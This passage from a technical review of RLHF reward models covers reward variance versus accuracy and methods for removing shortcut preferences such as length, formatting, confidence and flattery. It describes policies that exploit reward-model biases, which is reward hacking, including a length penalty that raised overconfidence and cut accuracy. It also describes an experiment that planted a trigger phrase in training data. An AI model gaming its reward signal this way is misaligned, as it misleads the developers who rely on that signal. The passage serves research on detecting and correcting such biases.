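For the clear answer, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 with the first model and 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 with the second. The less accurate model improves the policy 100 times faster at first because it separates the two answers the policy writes.

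Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given gain has a lower limit, which rises as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses falls. The limit scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to a thousandth raises the limit tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also change the variance, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

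They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model's score as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate one by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. Here are four of the six:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
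|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training directly on the true reward raised it more slowly than using one of the trained reward models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under such a trained model and sometimes fell.

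After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of the two. These figures are rough because they come from only six reward models. One of the six was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. The researchers say accurate models are usually harder to exploit. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

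Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's typical responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's. In the second experiment, the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between starting policies. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

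### What a policy shows about its reward model

A good policy doesn't prove that its reward model is accurate. Most of the decent reward models that Malik and colleagues tested produced similar policies despite very different benchmark scores. A reward for length alone can also produce a better policy in some tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. A strong penalty or a short training run may also have kept the policy away from responses that the reward model overrates. In the worked case above, a developer who sampled only 16 responses would see a large gain but not the later decline.

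A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model is inaccurate. The reward model may score that policy's responses too close together, or the developers may have trained for too long or on unsuitable prompts. Starting the reward model and the policy from different models can also reduce how much the policy improves, as it did in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

To attribute a difference between policies to their reward models, researchers need to keep the starting policy, prompts and training settings the same and compare the policies at several distances from the starting policy. Including a policy rewarded only for length shows how much of the gain requires a reward model. The judge should be independent of the reward models, because a judge trained on the same labels can share their errors and fail to detect them. Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model more directly than reinforcement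 learning does, since it leaves the policy unchanged. Malik and colleagues found that scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted best-of-n results well but were a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning results.

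## Changing what the reward model learns

Every correction to a reward model also tests what caused the preference being corrected. If researchers change only the training data and the score stops depending on response length, the model must have learned that dependence from the data. Changes to the loss, the network or the criteria for judging responses can reveal the source of a preference in the same way.

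### Changing the data

Developers can balance a dataset so that a shortcut feature no longer predicts the labels, but the result depends on what they balance. In the earlier example, the accurate response was the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs and annotators chose it 90% of the time, so the longer response won 74 times. In general, if the accurate response is longer in a share s of pairs and annotators choose it with probability a whatever its length,

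P(longer response wins) = s a + (1 − s)(1 − a)

This is 50% whenever s is one half, so choosing pairs in which the accurate response was shorter half the time removed the shortcut. But to choose pairs this way, developers have to know which response is more accurate, which is usually what they want the reward model to predict.

Another method needs only the lengths and the labels. Developers discard pairs that the longer response won until longer and shorter responses win equally often. In the example, they would discard 48 of the 74 such pairs. A regression on the remaining pairs still gives accuracy a weight of 2.20, but length now has a weight of −1.05. The annotators didn't care about length, but a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give longer answers lower scores. A similar effect may explain the newer models' penalty on verbose answers, which Fein and colleagues attributed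 to curated data.

Developers can also add counterfactual pairs instead of discarding real ones. *BiasReducer* tested two ways of doing this by further training five existing reward models. One follows RRM, a 2025 method that adds examples in which surface features no longer point to the winner. The other adds pairs in which the researchers had deliberately changed an attribute such as length. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

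| Test | Original models | RRM | Pairs with changed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 |
| Style-conflict pairs from Chatbot Arena | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench, a test of several biases | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 |

Both methods helped on average, but the pairs with changed attributes made one of the five models slightly worse on two of the tests. The figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned these two less carefully than their own. When the labels are the problem, relabelling can help much more, as it did when Movva and colleagues reversed annotators' votes against refusals.

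Researchers can also do the reverse and plant a shortcut. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each response independently, only one response has the phrase in 68% of pairs, and it is the chosen response in 94% of those pairs. They then added the phrase to 30% of the test responses, whether chosen or rejected. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2% on this test, compared with 70.6% when both the training and test data were clean. A model that followed the phrase whenever only one response had it, and otherwise judged as well as before, would score about 62%, so the phrase seems to have overridden nearly everything else. The base model may have contributed to this, though, because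 the researchers had first trained it to begin its own answers with the same phrase.

### Changing the loss or the network

A pair that teaches one model a shortcut may be harmless to another. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, therefore keep the whole dataset and adjust how much each pair counts as training proceeds. Before training, simple rules produce variants of each chosen response with, for example, plainer formatting or less padding. During training, the current model scores these variants against the same rejected response. The pair's sensitivity is

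s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of variants that lose)

where m is the original margin, m′ is the margin with a variant, and μ sets the extra penalty for a reversed preference. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is then multiplied by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the original margin is 1.5 and two variants have margins of 1.2 and 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the second variant's margin is −0.1 instead, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. One weakness is that the formula uses absolute differences, so a drop in margin from 6 to 5 counts as much as a drop from 1 to 0, although only the second puts the preference in doubt.

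These are the results on RM-Bench, in per cent, for reward models built on two sizes of Qwen3. The better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer one in Hard pairs:

| Model and loss | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary loss | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| 8B, ordinary loss | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

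The method probably improved the model's judgment of content as well as weakening its preference for elaborate style. Hard and Normal accuracy rose while Easy accuracy stayed level, whereas Easy accuracy would have fallen if only the style preference had weakened. In the earlier calculation that split the margin into content and a style bonus, the 4B results correspond to a style bonus that shrinks from about 0.79 to 0.67 and a content part that grows from about 0.66 to 0.78. The larger model gained less, and its overall score on *RewardBench 2* rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.6 for the smaller model.

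Liu and colleagues also varied when they calculated the weights. Weights fixed before training lowered the 4B model's average on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 66.4%, while weights updated throughout training raised it to 73.1%. The benefit therefore depends on finding the pairs that are misleading the model at each point in training, not merely on training less on some pairs. Nobody can identify those pairs before the model has learned any preferences.

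Yang and colleagues change the network instead. Their model, CausalRM, turns the hidden state into two lists of numbers, one meant for the causes of people's preferences and the other for everything else. Only the causal list determines the score. The loss is

L_c + λ_1 K_c + λ_2 K_n + λ_3 E − λ_4 L_n

L_c is the usual preference loss for scores based on the causal list. K_c and K_n penalise information in the causal and non-causal lists. E is the error in rebuilding the hidden state from both lists, and penalising it discourages the network from discarding information. L_n is the loss of a second scorer that tries to predict annotators' choices from the non-causal list. Training adjusts that scorer to reduce L_n, but L_n has a minus sign in the overall loss, so the rest of the network is trained to increase it.

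CausalRM reached 72.3% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model, and 62.3% compared with 59.7% on four other datasets. The planted phrase caused a drop of only 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model. On school and competition mathematics, a policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the test problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with the ordinary model.

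It is less clear why the method works, because nothing in the loss marks length or the planted phrase as non-causal. If length predicts the labels, it would help the second scorer, so the minus sign pushes length out of the non-causal list. The rebuilding term then favours keeping length in the causal list, where it can affect the score. The experiments show that CausalRM relies less on a few known shortcuts, but they don't show that it has separated causes from correlations.

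### Stating the criteria

Developers can also score several named qualities and add them up:

r(x, y) = w_1 q_1(x, y) + w_2 q_2(x, y) + … + w_n q_n(x, y)

Each q is a score for one quality, such as accuracy or brevity, and each w is its weight. Developers can inspect and change each weight. But a score may not measure the quality it is named after. For example, Nemotron-340B-Reward's "correctness" scores for right and wrong math answers largely overlapped.

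Developers can choose the weights themselves, leave the weighing to an AI judge or fit the weights to annotators' choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares the last two on pairs in which one response draws on stored memories about the user and the other doesn't. A language model reads ten labelled pairs at a time and proposes criteria that might explain the choices. After five rounds, it merges about fifty proposals into a short list, which had twelve criteria in one run. The researchers then fit

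P(response with memories chosen) = σ(b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_12 x_12)

where each x is a criterion's value for the pair, usually the difference between the two responses, and b is a general leaning for or against using memories. On 291 clear preferences, from people whose choices played no part in the fitting, this predicted 72.8% correctly. An AI judge that had the criteria but no weights managed 59.6%, and one without criteria 58.1%. Always choosing the response without memories would have scored 55.0%.

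The largest weights were for more headings (0.65) and greater length (0.57), followed by the relevance of the memories (0.39) and whether assumptions about the user were justified (0.32). Fitting the weights to people's choices thus brings their taste for length and formatting back into the score. A developer could set the weight for headings to zero, but the score would still favour longer responses.

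The weights also depend on how reliably each criterion is measured. A program can count headings perfectly, but an AI judge has to decide whether an assumption is justified, and Revel and colleagues found that AI judgments of features can change depending on which model makes them. Measurement errors can shift weight to other features, as in the earlier example with accuracy and length, so the larger weight on headings may be partly due to how easy they are to count.

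### When one shortcut replaces another

Lamparth raises an objection that applies to most of these corrections. Shortcut features are correlated with one another, so if developers remove one from the score, a policy may exploit another instead. A test on fixed responses can miss this. In a simple correction for length, researchers estimate on a test dataset how much the score depends on length, call this g, and subtract it:

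r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g × length(y)

The subtraction guarantees that the corrected score no longer depends on length in the regression on that dataset. But the policy writes new responses, in which the features may be related differently.

A small example shows the mechanism. A reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. Both features follow bell curves in the starting policy's responses, with correlation ρ. If the KL penalty has β = 1, the best possible policy raises average confidence by 0.5 + ρ under the original score and by 0.5 after developers remove the length bonus:

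| Correlation of length and confidence | Rise in confidence, original score | Rise in confidence, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, longer responses contain more hedging, so the bonus for length had been cancelling the bonus for confidence. Removing the length bonus makes the policy more confident, although the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. In the last row, which differs only in the starting policy, the same correction makes the policy less confident than it would have been.

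Lamparth sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the optimised policy:

| True quality | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A theorem then shows that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on which of four starting policies is used, while every measurement on the fixed test data stays the same. This holds even if the test includes each response's true quality, so scores on RM-Bench or *RewardBench 2* can't rule out substitution. A second theorem shows that comparing the policies optimised before and after the correction distinguishes these outcomes.

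The first theorem proves that the problem can stay hidden, but not that it is common. The second is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in the policy. Applying it also requires knowing the true quality and which features are shortcuts. The categories treat any change in another shortcut as a redirection, so a correction that also reduced overconfidence would count as a contaminated success.

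#### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether substitution happens in practice, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies for each value:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
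| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and flattery showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the decline, not reinforcement learning itself.

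The 15-point drop in accuracy is strong evidence that a length correction can do harm. The evidence that the policy had switched to exploiting confidence is weaker, because confidence rose by only 0.04. The correction may instead have removed useful content, cutting caveats along with facts or reasoning that helped the policy answer correctly. Training another policy with penalties on both length and confidence would help distinguish these explanations. The penalty was also a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate of how much this reward model overvalues length.

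#### Published corrections

Lamparth also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to scores and lengths and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. Fein and colleagues' removal of a linear direction did better, with gains for four of the five reward models.

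Flattery is also linked to shorter responses. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although it didn't do so measurably in the training experiment.

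None of the 30 published works in Lamparth's survey reported enough to rule out substitution. Five, counting the two retests, had a setting in which the policy's true quality fell. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track a full set of other shortcuts, and thirteen didn't measure the policy's true quality. The paper recommends optimising at least two different starting policies against a corrected reward model and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery together.

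### Correcting several biases or adapting to the prompt

One possible answer is to correct several shortcuts at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this during training, with the loss

−log σ(margin − λ_1 K) + λ_2 × (sum of squared correlations between the score and each shortcut)

K is close to 1 when the two responses are similar in length, tone and other listed features, and close to 0 when they differ. Similar pairs need a larger margin to reach the same loss, so training concentrates on pairs that the shortcuts can't explain. With λ_1 = 1 and a margin of 1, the force on the scores is 0.50 for a pair with matching features and 0.27 for a very different pair. The second term discourages any correlation between the scores and the listed shortcuts. If accurate answers tend to be longer, this term can push their scores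 too low, much as discarding pairs did.

*BiasReducer* instead edits a finished reward model and chooses the edits for each new dataset. For every attribute on its list, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, it finds a direction C in the hidden state that varies with the attribute. It then changes the output weights w to

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

At λ = 1, the score no longer depends on that direction, and a smaller λ removes only part of the dependence. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering held-out accuracy by more than a set limit. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, which doesn't require preference labels. The highest-ranked edit alone raised average accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, which is most of the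 gain reported earlier for several edits combined.

The researchers also trained two policies with an edited 7-billion-parameter reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10 and lower numbers better for verbosity and flattery:

| Policy and reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
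| Qwen3 4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This comes close to the test that Lamparth recommends, with two kinds of starting policy and more than one bias. The edits reduced verbosity and flattery without lowering quality. But these results don't cover confidence or factual accuracy, which got worse under the length penalty, and they depend on one reward model and one AI judge.

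A list of biases may always leave something out. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, avoid needing one by rewarding relevance to the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response. Each prompt has four responses by different writers, which pushes the decoder to use what they share and ignore their individual styles. The decoder's error e then enters the reward model's training, so that the final score is in effect

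r(x, y) − k e(x, y)

where k sets the strength of the correction. The decoder gave the lower error to a good response over a restyled version of it 87.7% of the time. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Refusals can look irrelevant by this measure, so Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one.

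The decoder was right only about half the time when it had to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. It evidently measures relevance rather than overall quality, so a wrong answer on the right subject may score no lower than a correct one. Repeating the question would also make the prompt easier to reconstruct, so a policy optimised against this score could learn to repeat questions instead of writing longer answers.
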